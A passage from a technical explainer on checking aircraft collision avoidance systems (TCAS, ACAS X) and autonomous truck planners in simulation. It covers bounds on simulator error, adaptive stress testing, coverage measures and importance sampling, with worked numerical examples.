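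Stroeve drew no overall conclusion about which system is safer, because the study used a development version of ACAS X and did not mix the encounters in realistic proportions. Those proportions matter because either system can cause a near mid-air collision as well as prevent one. In a matching set of narrow misses, with sensor errors and standard pilots, ACAS X caused 4.9 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters and TCAS caused 3.4. In the main set, under the same conditions, there were 5.0 fewer near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters with ACAS X than with TCAS. ACAS X would therefore have more near mid-air collisions overall if such narrow misses outnumbered the encounters in the main set by more than about 3.4 to 1. The actual ratio can only be estimated with a model fitted to real traffic. A 2022 study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used such a model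 and found a safety benefit of 16% to 24% for ACAS X when pilots followed their advisories.

The comparison also exposed a flaw in the usual adjustment for altimeter error. Engineers take the vertical separation from a run with perfect sensors and add a random error, with a standard deviation of about 76 feet for two aircraft at 12,000 feet. They then calculate the chance that the true separation was below 100 feet. This ignores how the error might change the advisory itself. In one encounter where only one crew responded to TCAS, the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet apart in another, though the runs differed only in their random sensor errors. That gap is far too large for the usual adjustment to account for.

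In encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed, the adjustment gave estimates 5% to 8% too low for TCAS and 9% to 39% too low for ACAS X. Stroeve suggests in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the developers of ACAS X may have tuned it to a simulator that used this adjustment, making it less robust to real altimeter errors. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but repeated tuning in any simulator carries this risk because it favors designs that exploit the simulator's errors. Stroeve recommends that the final validation use methods sufficiently independent of those used in design.

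The usual treatment of pilots has a similar gap, because it leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. Engineers simulate one case in which both crews respond and another in which only one does, then average the two according to the response rate. For ACAS X and a 90% response rate, this gives 0.9 × 34 + 0.1 × 398, or about 71 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, far below the 211 in the last row of the table. If each crew has an independent 10% chance of ignoring its advisories, both respond in 81% of encounters, one responds in 18% and neither does in 1%. In this set, encounters in which neither crew responds always end in a near mid-air collision, so the total is 0.81 × 34 + 0.18 × 398 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 199.

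A crew that responds slowly can be worse than one that never responds. In another of Stroeve's examples, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart vertically when one crew ignored ACAS X, but had a near mid-air collision when that crew responded slowly. By the time the slow crew began to level off as first advised, the other aircraft had started to climb on a new advisory.

The response rate is uncertain. Stroeve cites a survey of 3,800 pilots that implied about 11% of advisories go unfollowed, and an analysis of 80,955 US encounters in which pilots responded to only 62% of first advisories to climb or descend. The 10% non-response rate in the simulations may therefore be optimistic.

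### Überlingen and the missing controller

None of these pilot models includes a crew that manoeuvres against its advisory, as one crew did over Überlingen in 2002. A few seconds before TCAS issued its climb advisory, the controller had told that crew to descend.

A simulation in which each pilot ignores advisories at random would not reproduce the Überlingen collision well. The controller gave the contradictory instruction because the aircraft were converging, so the conflict that triggered TCAS also gave the crew a reason to disobey it. The correlated encounter model captures how controllers affect flight paths before an alert, but not how their instructions affect a pilot's response to one. To test for a similar collision, engineers would need to simulate a controller who sometimes notices the conflict late and gives an instruction that contradicts the advisory. International procedures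 now require pilots to follow the advisory in such a case, but engineers still need data on how often they do.

### How simulator error limits claims about rare failures

Suppose that a simulator always produces the right outcome for a given scenario, but draws scenarios with slightly wrong probabilities. The total variation distance *d* measures how wrong they are. It is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. Since failure is itself an event,

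*P*(real failure) ≤ *P*(simulated failure) + *d*

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the same principle. If two sets of trajectories differ by at most *d*, then any score calculated from them, such as the robustness margin in the previous section, also differs by at most *d*.

The bound is almost useless for rare failures. If the system fails in 1 in 10 million simulated scenarios and *d* is 0.001, the real failure probability could be as high as 0.0010001, about 10,000 times the simulated one. This would happen if the two distributions agreed closely except that one real scenario in a thousand was of a kind the simulator never draws, and the system always failed in scenarios of that kind.

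Real simulators are unlikely to get *d* even as low as 0.001. The encounter model's error on altitude crossings was about one percentage point, and at least 0.4 points after allowing for chance in the 10,000 simulated encounters, so its *d* is at least 0.004. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which the estimated distance between two sets of trajectories is about 0.129, so the bound on any failure probability can't fall below 12.9%.

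Narrower measures of the difference between simulation and reality have the same weakness. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) compares only the cost of each run and counts only shifts towards higher costs in reality, so a pessimistic simulator is not penalized. But the allowance for error is still a fixed amount added to the simulated probability of failure, and for a rare failure, that amount will usually be much larger than the probability itself.

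A bound on the ratio of the two distributions is much more informative. If no scenario is more than *R* times as likely in reality as in the simulation, then

*P*(real failure) ≤ *R* × *P*(simulated failure)

This follows because the failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the scenarios in which the system fails, and the simulator makes none of these more than *R* times too small. With *R* = 5 and a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10 million, the real rate is at most 5 in 10 million. The ratio needs to hold only for scenarios in which the system fails, so the simulator can be inaccurate about harmless encounters.

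By this measure, the encounter model's known errors look small. Altitude crossings were 9% more common in the radar data than in the simulation, and very slow approaches were less common. If the model were otherwise exact, correcting for the crossings would raise the estimated failure rate by at most 9%.

*R* is infinite if the simulator never draws an encounter that can happen and that makes the system fail. Adding one to every count in the tables helps, but it can't restore encounters the filters removed. Engineers can also draw half of the simulated encounters from the fitted model and half from a much broader distribution. This at most doubles *R* for encounters the fitted model already covers, and it gives stranger ones a probability above zero.

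Some scenarios will remain for which nobody can defend a ratio. Their total real probability has to be added to the bound:

*P*(real failure) ≤ *R* × *P*(simulated failure) + *P*(real scenario outside the ratio)

Data alone can't make the last term small enough. Suppose the 411,867 recorded encounters were independent draws from real traffic and none were of this kind. Engineers could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that such encounters make up less than about 7 in a million. That bound is still about 70 times the simulated failure rate in the example. To justify a lower bound, they need other grounds, such as physical limits on how fast an aircraft can climb or turn.

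All of this assumes that the simulator predicts each scenario's outcome correctly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) addresses errors in the outcome by bounding the gap between a model's predicted next state and the average next state of a noisier system, with a separate bound for each state and control input. Engineers could then require a small gap when the aircraft are close together and accept a larger one otherwise. But the bound covers only a single step, so errors can accumulate over an encounter. It also limits only the average error, so rare large errors are still possible.

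### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Engineers can also run some scenarios both in simulation and in reality, then use the difference in failure rates to correct the simulated estimate. Suppose the system fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 scenarios tried both ways, it fails three times in simulation and five times in reality. The difference is 2 in 50, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that matched pairs are often hard to obtain, and that assuming a maximum gap between simulation and reality instead fails if the assumption is wrong.

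Their own method needs neither and tests a candidate failure rate by betting against it, starting with one unit of wealth. Before each real trial, it places a bet that would be fair if the candidate were the true rate. In that case, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so if it does, the method rejects the candidate at 95% confidence.

Simulators help set the size of the bets. For a candidate failure rate of 50%, a cautious bet might multiply the wealth by 1.5 after each pass and by 0.5 after each failure, so eight passes in a row would raise it to 25.6 and reject that rate. If the simulators predict few failures, the bets can be larger, multiplying the wealth by 1.9 after a pass and by 0.1 after a failure, and five passes in a row are enough. If the simulators are wrong, failures quickly shrink the wealth and the method needs more trials, but its guarantee still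 holds because only real outcomes change the wealth.

In Chen and Weng's experiments, the method narrowed the range of possible values by about 52% compared with existing methods, and by about 32% when there were 30 or fewer real trials. It can't replace real experience for very rare failures, because even with the largest bets allowed, it would need about 30 million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

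### What regulators ask of a simulator

Regulators of automated driving accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a test track or a public road. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario being tested, and that its results correlate with physical tests.

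The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, sets out a longer credibility assessment, and UN guidelines contain a similar one. The manufacturer must describe what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces real data, how sound its code and data are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating conditions. Neither regulation sets a single accuracy figure for every simulator.

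A simulator's correlation with physical tests is easiest to show for ordinary driving, where its errors matter least to the estimate of rare failures. The EU assessment also calls for a sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that affect the results most, which can show where checking is needed. In Stroeve's simulations, how pilots responded was usually the most influential input, and it mattered far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X.

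## Searching the simulation for failures

Most simulated encounters end safely, so engineers who draw them at random learn little about how a good system fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a test in which a development version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about one of every 5,700 encounters drawn from an encounter model. To find failures faster, engineers use a search algorithm that learns from earlier runs which events to choose in the next run to make a failure more likely. These events, such as an intruder's manoeuvre or an error in a sensor reading, are called disturbances.

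### Any failure or the most likely one

Falsification is the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate a requirement. One such sequence shows that the system does not always meet the requirement, but it may be of little practical interest. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment, causing a collision that no driving software could avoid.

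Most likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of the disturbances. Suppose that in each second an intruder aircraft holds its course with probability 0.9, climbs with probability 0.05 and descends with probability 0.05. If one collision requires it to climb, descend and climb again, that sequence has probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. If another requires it to hold its course for two seconds and then descend, the probability is 0.9² × 0.05, or 0.0405, which is 324 times higher. Falsification may stop at either collision, but most likely failure analysis should return the second. If the disturbance model is poor, the analysis could rank the wrong failure first.

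### What each search method needs from the simulator

A search also needs to score the runs that pass, so that it can distinguish those that nearly failed from those that passed easily. The usual scores are the robustness margin and the miss distance, the distance between the two vehicles at their closest point.

Optimisation methods treat a whole sequence of disturbances as one input. As Corso and colleagues explain, the simulator only has to accept a sequence and return a score. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a sequence and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Evolutionary algorithms combine and alter the most dangerous sequences found so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to choose the next sequence. The weakness of these methods is the number of possible sequences, which reaches 10⁵⁰ when one of ten disturbances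 is chosen each second for 50 seconds.

Tree search builds sequences of disturbances step by step and reuses their shared beginnings. One version, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already reached and tries a disturbance that moves the simulation closer to the target. This requires a simulator that exposes its state and can either restart from a saved state or repeat a run exactly.

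Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next disturbance from the current state. Many of its algorithms need only a simulator that can reset and step forward, and they work even when the simulation includes random events that the search doesn't control. But training can take many simulation runs and can fail if the settings are poor.

All these methods take a lot of computing time when each run is slow. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combined an evolutionary search with two driving simulators, a detailed one and a simplified one that ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast. A classifier, trained beforehand, predicted whether the two would agree on passing or failing a scenario, and the search used the detailed simulator whenever the classifier predicted a disagreement. On average, this search found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator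 as a search using that simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The classifier matters because the simplified simulators can miss real failures as well as produce false ones. One of them gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles, so it could not reveal failures to detect obstacles.

### Adaptive stress testing step by step

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. The learning program is called the adversary. In each simulated second it picks a disturbance *x*, the simulator moves from its state *s* to the next one, and the adversary receives a reward:

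- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step, where *p* is the probability of the disturbance
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −*d* if the run ends without a failure, where *d* is the miss distance

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is also the most probable. Suppose the bonus is zero and distances are in feet. If everything else in the run is nearly certain, a run that reaches a near mid-air collision through three manoeuvres, each with a probability of 0.01, scores about 3 × ln 0.01, or −13.8, and a run that needs only one scores about −4.6. A run of ordinary flying in which the aircraft miss each other by 800 feet scores about −800. The bonus has to be large enough that a safe run never scores higher than a failure.

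Including the miss distance in the reward makes a large practical difference. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, first defined the reward for any safe run as minus infinity. That reward did not distinguish near misses from wide ones, so the adversary searched largely at random until it found a failure.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with its internal state hidden, so the adversary could not save a state and return to it. The researchers therefore had the adversary choose a seed for the simulator's random number generator each second, instead of choosing a manoeuvre directly. A seed is a starting number that fully determines the generator's output, so the adversary could return to any earlier moment by restarting the simulation and replaying the same seeds.

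The adversary explored these seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps the average total reward *Q* that followed each choice. At a point it has visited *N* times, it either tries a new seed or repeats the old one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(log *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times it has tried that seed and *c* controls how much it explores. With *c* = 100 and 55 visits, a seed tried 50 times with an average of −300 gets −272. A seed tried only five times with an average of −350 gets −260, so the search tries that one again despite its lower average. From the first new point it reaches, it finishes the run with random seeds and then updates the averages along the path.

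### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which the FAA was still developing. They drew 100 starting situations for two aircraft from an encounter model and ran 2,000 simulations from each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 situations. With three aircraft converging on one point and 1,000 simulations per starting situation, it found a near mid-air collision in 25 of 100. Plain random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

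In these tests, the sensors were perfect and the pilots always followed their advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three. The adversary controlled the pilots' turns and speed changes throughout, as well as how they flew when they were not responding to an advisory.

In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between a climb advisory and the pilot's response. The pilot was by then below the other aircraft and began climbing towards it. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but another three-second delay left too little time to avoid a near mid-air collision, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases, a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the advisory before complying, or a level aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. The last case would happen less often in reality than in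 the simulation, because the simulated pilots ignored the traffic alerts that normally come before an advisory.

The three-aircraft search found a coordination problem. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs to decide which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below. In some encounters all three received conflicting messages, so ACAS X gave all three the same vertical rate and they closed on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

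Lee and colleagues also ran a later ACAS X prototype and TCAS side by side, rewarding the adversary when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. From 2,700 starting situations, with 3,000 iterations each, the search found 28 such runs, from only 10 of the starting situations. When the adversary was instead rewarded for runs in which only TCAS failed, the search found 39, from 22 starting situations. In one of the 28 runs, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting earlier. ACAS X's optimised table often delays alerts to avoid needless ones, and in this run the climbing aircraft could not level off in time.

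### Stress testing a commercial truck planner

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple, academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied them to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the disturbances are errors in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

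The team compared three methods. Monte Carlo simulation drew the errors at random, while adaptive stress testing trained an adversary to choose them. Diffusion-based failure sampling trained a generative model on random error sequences. It then kept the 30% of the model's samples that brought the vehicles closest together, retrained on those and repeated the process. Each learned method had about 1,000 training runs before the evaluation shown here.

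| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 2,000 random runs took 26 hours and found no failures. A simple textbook driver model collided in 40.1% of random runs, so random simulation was enough to reveal failures in a weak planner but not in a good one.

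Adaptive stress testing had by far the highest collision rate, but its collisions required much less likely errors (a log-probability further below zero) and tended to repeat one pattern, a problem called mode collapse. Diffusion-based sampling produced only nine collisions, but they were more likely and more varied. An engineer would learn more about how the truck is most likely to crash from these nine collisions than from hundreds of nearly identical, improbable ones.

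Even the failures that the model rates as more likely may be unlikely on the road, because the researchers assumed the truck's sensor errors instead of measuring them. They used a normal distribution meant to represent the worst errors that a perception requirement would allow. The model also scores the error at each moment separately, so it rates a steady bias to one side as extremely improbable, although a badly calibrated sensor could produce one.

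### What engineers at a car company thought

Song, Nouri and colleagues presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at a long-established car company for their review *From Research to Practice*, published in May 2026. The papers were about testing end-to-end driving systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data into a driving plan. Sixteen proposed ways to generate dangerous scenarios.

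The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, and the company already used techniques similar to some of them. Their main concern was realism. They doubted that tiny changes to pixels in a camera image matched anything a real camera would record, and they found some scenarios generated by reinforcement learning hard to interpret. But they recognised the problem behind a test that altered a pedestrian's clothing, because they had seen cars fail to detect people whose clothes blended into the background.

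Other obstacles were practical. Even simple scenarios have many parameters to search, and many of the company's scenarios were recordings that its tools couldn't freely modify. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods. They judged the methods from presentations, without running them, so their comments are better evidence about barriers to adoption than about which method finds the most important failures.

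The practitioners gave a high rating to one method that calculates the hardest scenario a vehicle could still handle, given its braking and acceleration. Any collision is therefore avoidable, and they expected such scenarios to show differences between software versions most clearly.

### From a list of failures to a repair

Engineers first need to check that a failure isn't an artefact of the simulator, for example by repeating it in a more detailed one. They can then separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. Warner and colleagues did this by calculating the braking needed to prevent each collision. A truck closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 10 metres ahead must slow by 5 metres per second every second. If the gap is 5 metres, it must slow by 10, which exceeds the limit of 7 that they set for the truck. Of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, they classed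 four as unavoidable and five as failures of the planner. If the braking is calculated too late, a collision can be classed as unavoidable because the truck ignored a merging car for too long, even though braking earlier might easily have prevented it.

The next step is to group the failures by cause, since one fault can produce hundreds of them. Lee and colleagues sorted theirs by hand. Warner and colleagues took 300 failures from adaptive stress testing and applied principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that account for much of the variation in data. They then clustered the results into three groups. When they replayed the typical error sequence from each group, it caused collisions again, so engineers had three patterns to investigate instead of 300 runs.

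After a repair, engineers have to rerun the cases that failed, search for new failures and recheck the other requirements. A change that made ACAS X alert sooner, for example, could also cause more needless alerts. Engineers can also run the old and new versions side by side, as Lee and colleagues did with TCAS and ACAS X, to find cases where only the new version fails.

Engineers should also keep some scenarios out of the repair process. Otherwise they may tune the system to the tests, and its pass rate will rise even if it is no safer in other scenarios. The risk is greatest when failures feed directly into training, as they can when developers combine falsification with reinforcement learning. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) combines the two for ships.

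The unseen scenarios have to differ in kind from those used for repair. Warner and colleagues' adversary, trained at one cut-in distance, caused a collision in all 200 runs at distances 5 metres longer or shorter. Engineers who repaired the planner using the original distance and kept the other two for the final test would be testing almost the same failure again. It is safer to hold back whole groups of failures, or to have another team run a new search.

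### Why a search gives neither a failure rate nor a proof

Each of Lee and colleagues' 100 searches took the worst of 2,000 runs from one starting situation, so the near mid-air collisions in 18 of them do not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. The figure of one in 5,700 comes from a later version, but it gives an idea of how much lower the failure rate can be than the share of searches that find a near mid-air collision.

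The share of searches that find a failure also depends on the search method. *Where World Models Break* (2026) compares three methods on the same 12,016 candidate inputs to a learned world model, with 64 tries per search. Random search reached the failure threshold in 10.9% of searches, and two guided methods reached it in 40.6% and 54.7%. The model and the candidates were the same each time, so none of these figures can be the model's failure rate in use. To estimate a rate from scenarios chosen to be dangerous, engineers have to reweight the results by how likely each scenario is, as in importance sampling.

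A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. In the other 82 of Lee and colleagues' searches, either no near mid-air collision was possible from that starting situation or the search missed it, and the result can't be used to tell which. Small changes to the search can determine whether it finds a failure. When Warner and colleagues raised the learning rate, a training setting, from 0.0003 to 0.001 and kept the truck planner the same, the share of runs in which their adversary caused a collision fell from 96% to 3%.

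Random simulation can put an upper limit on the failure rate. The truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which supports a collision rate below 0.15% in that scenario, at 95% confidence. A guided search gives no such limit, because each run depends on earlier ones and the runs are not a random sample from the model. Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure engineers can be that a system is safe after finding no failure.

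### Measuring coverage

One response is to measure how much of the space of possible scenarios the tests have covered. Corso and colleagues describe a measure based on the distance from each point of a grid over that space to the nearest test, capped at the grid spacing. Coverage is one minus the ratio of the average capped distance to the spacing.

Suppose the only variable is a pedestrian's speed, from 0 to 4 metres per second, and engineers have tested 0, 1.2 and 1.9. With grid points 1 metre per second apart, the distances from each grid point to the nearest test, measured in grid spacings and capped at 1, are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.46, so coverage is 54%. Halving the grid spacing reduces coverage from the same three tests to 31%. A target such as "90% coverage" is therefore meaningful only if engineers can justify their choice of grid.

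Grids also become impossible to cover when there are many variables. Parashar and colleagues describe each scenario in one of their driving tests with 384 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half would create more than 10¹¹⁵ regions, and no test programme could visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

Another measure, star discrepancy, checks whether the number of tests in each region is proportional to the region's size. Engineers can also measure what share of the states the simulation reaches, but if many states are unreachable, this coverage will never approach 100%. Engineers can instead stop when new tests add little coverage, though this may only mean that the search is stuck.

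Parashar and colleagues score a search by the average distance between the failures it finds, so that finding the same failure repeatedly lowers the score. On a set of recorded drives, a search that selected scenarios only for being unfamiliar scored 0.91, but just 11% of its scenarios were failures. A search with no incentive to explore scored 0.48, and 32% of its scenarios were failures. Their method, which combines the two approaches, scored 0.78, with 24% failures. A search can score high and still miss kinds of failure, because two tight clusters of failures far apart also have a large average distance.

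In Song and colleagues' review, practitioners gave one of their two highest ratings to the question of how to argue that testing is complete, but only one of the 17 papers addressed it. That left the company without an answer about what coverage to aim for, what level was achievable, how to measure coverage or how it related to safety.

All of these measures also apply only to the disturbances that engineers chose to include. The ACAS X searches, for example, did not include crews that never follow their advisories.

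## Estimating how often the system fails

To estimate a failure rate, engineers need scenarios drawn with known probabilities, and a guided search doesn't provide them. In Monte Carlo simulation, they draw *N* scenarios independently from a model of real use. If *k* runs fail, the estimated failure probability is *k*/*N*.

To find the error in this estimate, score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. If the true failure probability is *p*, one score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *N* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The standard error is the square root of that variance. Dividing it by *p* gives the relative error:

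relative error = √((1 − *p*)/(*pN*)) ≈ 1/√(*pN*)

The approximation holds when *p* is small. Since *pN* is the expected number of failures, the estimate's precision depends on how many failures engineers see, and a million extra runs that all pass add very little. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, and 1% requires 10,000.

If a system's failure probability is 1 in a million, observing 100 failures takes about 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. Whether that is practical depends on the simulator. Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory could run a million encounters in three and a half hours, so 100 million would take about two weeks. The truck simulations by Warner and colleagues took 26 hours for 2,000 runs, and at that speed 100 million would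 take about 150 years.

### The large TCAS and ACAS X studies

In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters to decide whether airlines should replace version 7.0. The new version changed when TCAS reverses an advisory, because the Überlingen collision had exposed a weakness in the earlier reversal rules. It also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by changing vertical speed in the wrong direction.

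The table gives the risk ratios, along with earlier results for version 7.0 from a model of European traffic.

| Situation | Version 7.0, US model | Version 7.1, US model | Version 7.0, European model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both aircraft carry TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Both carry TCAS but one pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% |
| Only one aircraft carries TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% |

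Engineers can convert a risk ratio into a rate once they know how often encounters happen. The US radar data contained 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, and about 0.0031 of the simulated encounters ended in a near mid-air collision without TCAS. With version 7.1 and two responsive pilots, the risk ratio is 0.0159, so the rate is 0.0163 × 0.0031 × 0.0159, or about one near mid-air collision per 1.2 million flight hours.

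The two versions' risk ratios in the top row differ by only about 1%. Plain random draws would be too imprecise to measure that difference, because 500,000 encounters would produce only about 25 near mid-air collisions under either version, for a relative error of 20%. The team made the comparison possible by running both versions on the same encounters and drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur. They found that upgrading would prevent 11.8 near mid-air collisions per billion flight hours and cause 0.67 new ones.

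Changing the traffic model made far more difference than changing the software. When one pilot ignored TCAS, switching to the European model more than doubled the risk ratio, partly because more of its aircraft were climbing or descending, which makes their altitude harder to predict. The standard error covers only random sampling variation, not errors in the simulator.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a much larger study. It compared ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, with TCAS 7.1 in encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The team avoided most of the simulations by running only encounters in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Both systems give only vertical instructions, which rarely change the horizontal distance much, so wider encounters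 are unlikely to become near mid-air collisions. Running the remaining 9 million encounters with different combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour took about 140 million simulations and three months on cloud computers.

When pilots followed their advisories, the risk ratio across all traffic was about 4.9% for TCAS and between 3.7% and 4.2% for ACAS Xa, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast their positions. Without either system, the encounters represented 3,835 near mid-air collisions, so these ratios correspond to roughly 188 with TCAS and roughly 142 to 161 with ACAS Xa.

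If TCAS's 188 and ACAS Xa's 161 were raw failure counts from two separate sets of encounters, they would differ by only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. EUROCONTROL ran both systems on the same encounters and looked at the cases where the outcomes differed. For example, both systems might fail in 148 encounters, only TCAS in 40 and only ACAS Xa in 13. The totals would still be 188 and 161, but a 40 to 13 split would be very unlikely if the systems were equally safe. EUROCONTROL's actual comparison gave more than 99% confidence that ACAS Xa was safer overall.

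When both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, the risk ratio was below 0.2% for both ACAS Xa and TCAS. About 4 of some 2,280 near mid-air collisions remained, and a count that small has a relative error of 50%. The team therefore devoted 6.6 million of the 9 million encounters to one altitude band, from 5,000 to 13,500 feet, and scaled the results back down. In that band ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS, again with more than 99% confidence. It traced the problem to encounters in which one aircraft follows another up or down and ACAS Xa tells a pilot to level off on the far side of the other's altitude.

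EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa in Europe. The loss in that band was about a tenth of the overall benefit, and ACAS Xa was about 47% safer than TCAS when one pilot ignored the advisories. A study a tenth of the size could have supported the same recommendation but missed the weakness.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and giving each a smaller weight to compensate. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real use, and let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum of *P*(*x*)*I*(*x*) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by another probability, *Q*(*x*), leaves the sum unchanged:

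*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *I*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) · [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] · *I*(*x*)

Engineers can therefore draw scenarios from *Q*, called the proposal, and count each failure as *w* = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) instead of 1. If a manoeuvre occurs in one encounter in 1,000 and the proposal includes it in half of the simulated encounters, each failure involving it counts as 1/500. With enough samples, the average count per scenario approaches the failure rate under *P*, as long as the proposal gives every possible failure a probability above zero.

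To choose their proposal distribution, Espindle and colleagues first ran a million plain encounters and looked at where TCAS failed. Most failures began with aircraft already on course to pass very close to each other. Their proposal therefore put the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally in 95% of encounters and within 100 feet vertically in 47.5%. About 45% of encounters met both conditions, compared with about 0.3% in the traffic model.

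The gain is easiest to calculate when a single number describes the scenario. Suppose a disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if it exceeds 4. The failure probability is 3.17 in 100,000. Engineers instead draw from a normal distribution centred on 4, so about half of the runs fail. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight:

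*w*(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) / e^(−(*x* − 4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4*x*)

Five invented draws show the arithmetic.

| Disturbance | Result | Contribution to the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 | Pass | 0 |
| 3.6 | Pass | 0 |
| 4.2 | Fail | 0.0001507 |
| 4.9 | Fail | 0.0000092 |
| 5.5 | Fail | 0.0000008 |

The contributions add up to 0.0001607, and dividing by 5 gives an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000. These values were picked to bring the estimate close to the true value. An estimate from five random draws would have a relative error of about 95%.

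The average squared contribution is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting *p*² leaves a variance of 4.52 × 10⁻⁹, whose square root is 2.12 times *p*. A larger sample of 10,000 runs therefore has a relative error of 2.12/√10,000, or about 2%. Plain simulation needs about 70 million runs to reach the same relative error.

### A failure region the sampler never visits

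Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance is below −4.2. This has a probability of 1.33 in 100,000, which raises the total failure probability to 4.50 in 100,000. The proposal centred on 4 gives such disturbances a probability above zero, so the estimate is still correct in the long run. But the chance of drawing even one in 10,000 runs is about one in a trillion.

In practice, the engineers get the same estimate as before, 3.17 in 100,000, with a reported relative error of 2%. They have missed about 30% of the risk, and the true value is 20 reported standard errors from their estimate. Their data don't show this, because the program calculates the error from the weights of the sampled failures. If the sampler did draw −4.2, that run would have a weight of about 59 billion, and the estimated probability would jump to nearly 6 million.

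*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term under-coverage for a proposal that neglects part of the failure region. Owen (2018) warns in his lecture notes, *Monte Carlo*, that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance. The infinite variance may go unnoticed because the variance calculated from any finite set of runs is finite.

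Engineers can cover both regions with little computation once they know about them. If they draw half of the runs from a distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4.2, 10,000 runs estimate the total failure probability of 4.50 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 2.3%. For a collision avoidance system, the second region might be encounters in which the system's own advisory causes the danger. A proposal distribution that generated only aircraft already on a collision course would miss these encounters.

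### Letting the simulations choose the proposal

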